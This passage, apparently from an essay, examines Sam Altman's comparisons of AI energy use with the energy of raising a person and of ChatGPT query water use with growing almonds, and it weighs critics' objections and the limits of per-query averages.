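If the critics are right, the energy used to raise a person shouldn't be counted. Leaving it out lowers a person's energy for a ten-minute task from 52 Wh to 17 Wh. That is still far more than the 0.68 Wh for an AI answer, which includes a share of Grok 4's training energy, assuming ChatGPT's traffic. The objection therefore removes Altman's point about the 20 years of food, but not his efficiency claim for this kind of work.

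The best reply is that comparing the energy two things use doesn't rank their worth. FAO calculates what children need to eat so that governments can feed them properly, and this doesn't imply that children are machines. Altman didn't suggest spending less on people, and he was objecting to a comparison that he said others had made. Others had compared AI with people before him. Tomlinson and colleagues, for example, compared their carbon emissions, though the result favoured AI.

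That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison itself is demeaning, but a weaker defence of Altman's wording. He could have made his whole case without mentioning childhood, and people can easily hear "before you get smart" as describing a child as an unfinished product.

### Water and almonds

Altman made a similar argument about water in September 2026, when he said on the Sources Podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*). He called this "total true water accounting", covering more than a single data centre, but warned that he was "doing this from memory" and might be wrong.

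The number is consistent with his 2025 blog post, where he put the water use of a query at 0.000085 gallons. At that rate, 38,000 queries use 3.2 gallons, or 12 litres, which is a plausible figure for growing an almond. At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would use as much water daily as it takes to grow about 66,000 almonds, roughly 80 kg of nuts. If water use rises in proportion to energy, Hausfather's eight weeks of heavy coding with agents took as much water as growing 13 almonds.

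If Altman's figure per query is right, he has a good case that an ordinary user's share is tiny, but OpenAI hasn't published the method behind it. Asking ChatGPT a question also doesn't reduce how many almonds are grown or how much people eat, so the water and energy it uses are additional. Water shortages are local, and a town deciding whether to supply a new data centre needs to know how much that site will draw in a dry summer, which can't be worked out from an average per query.
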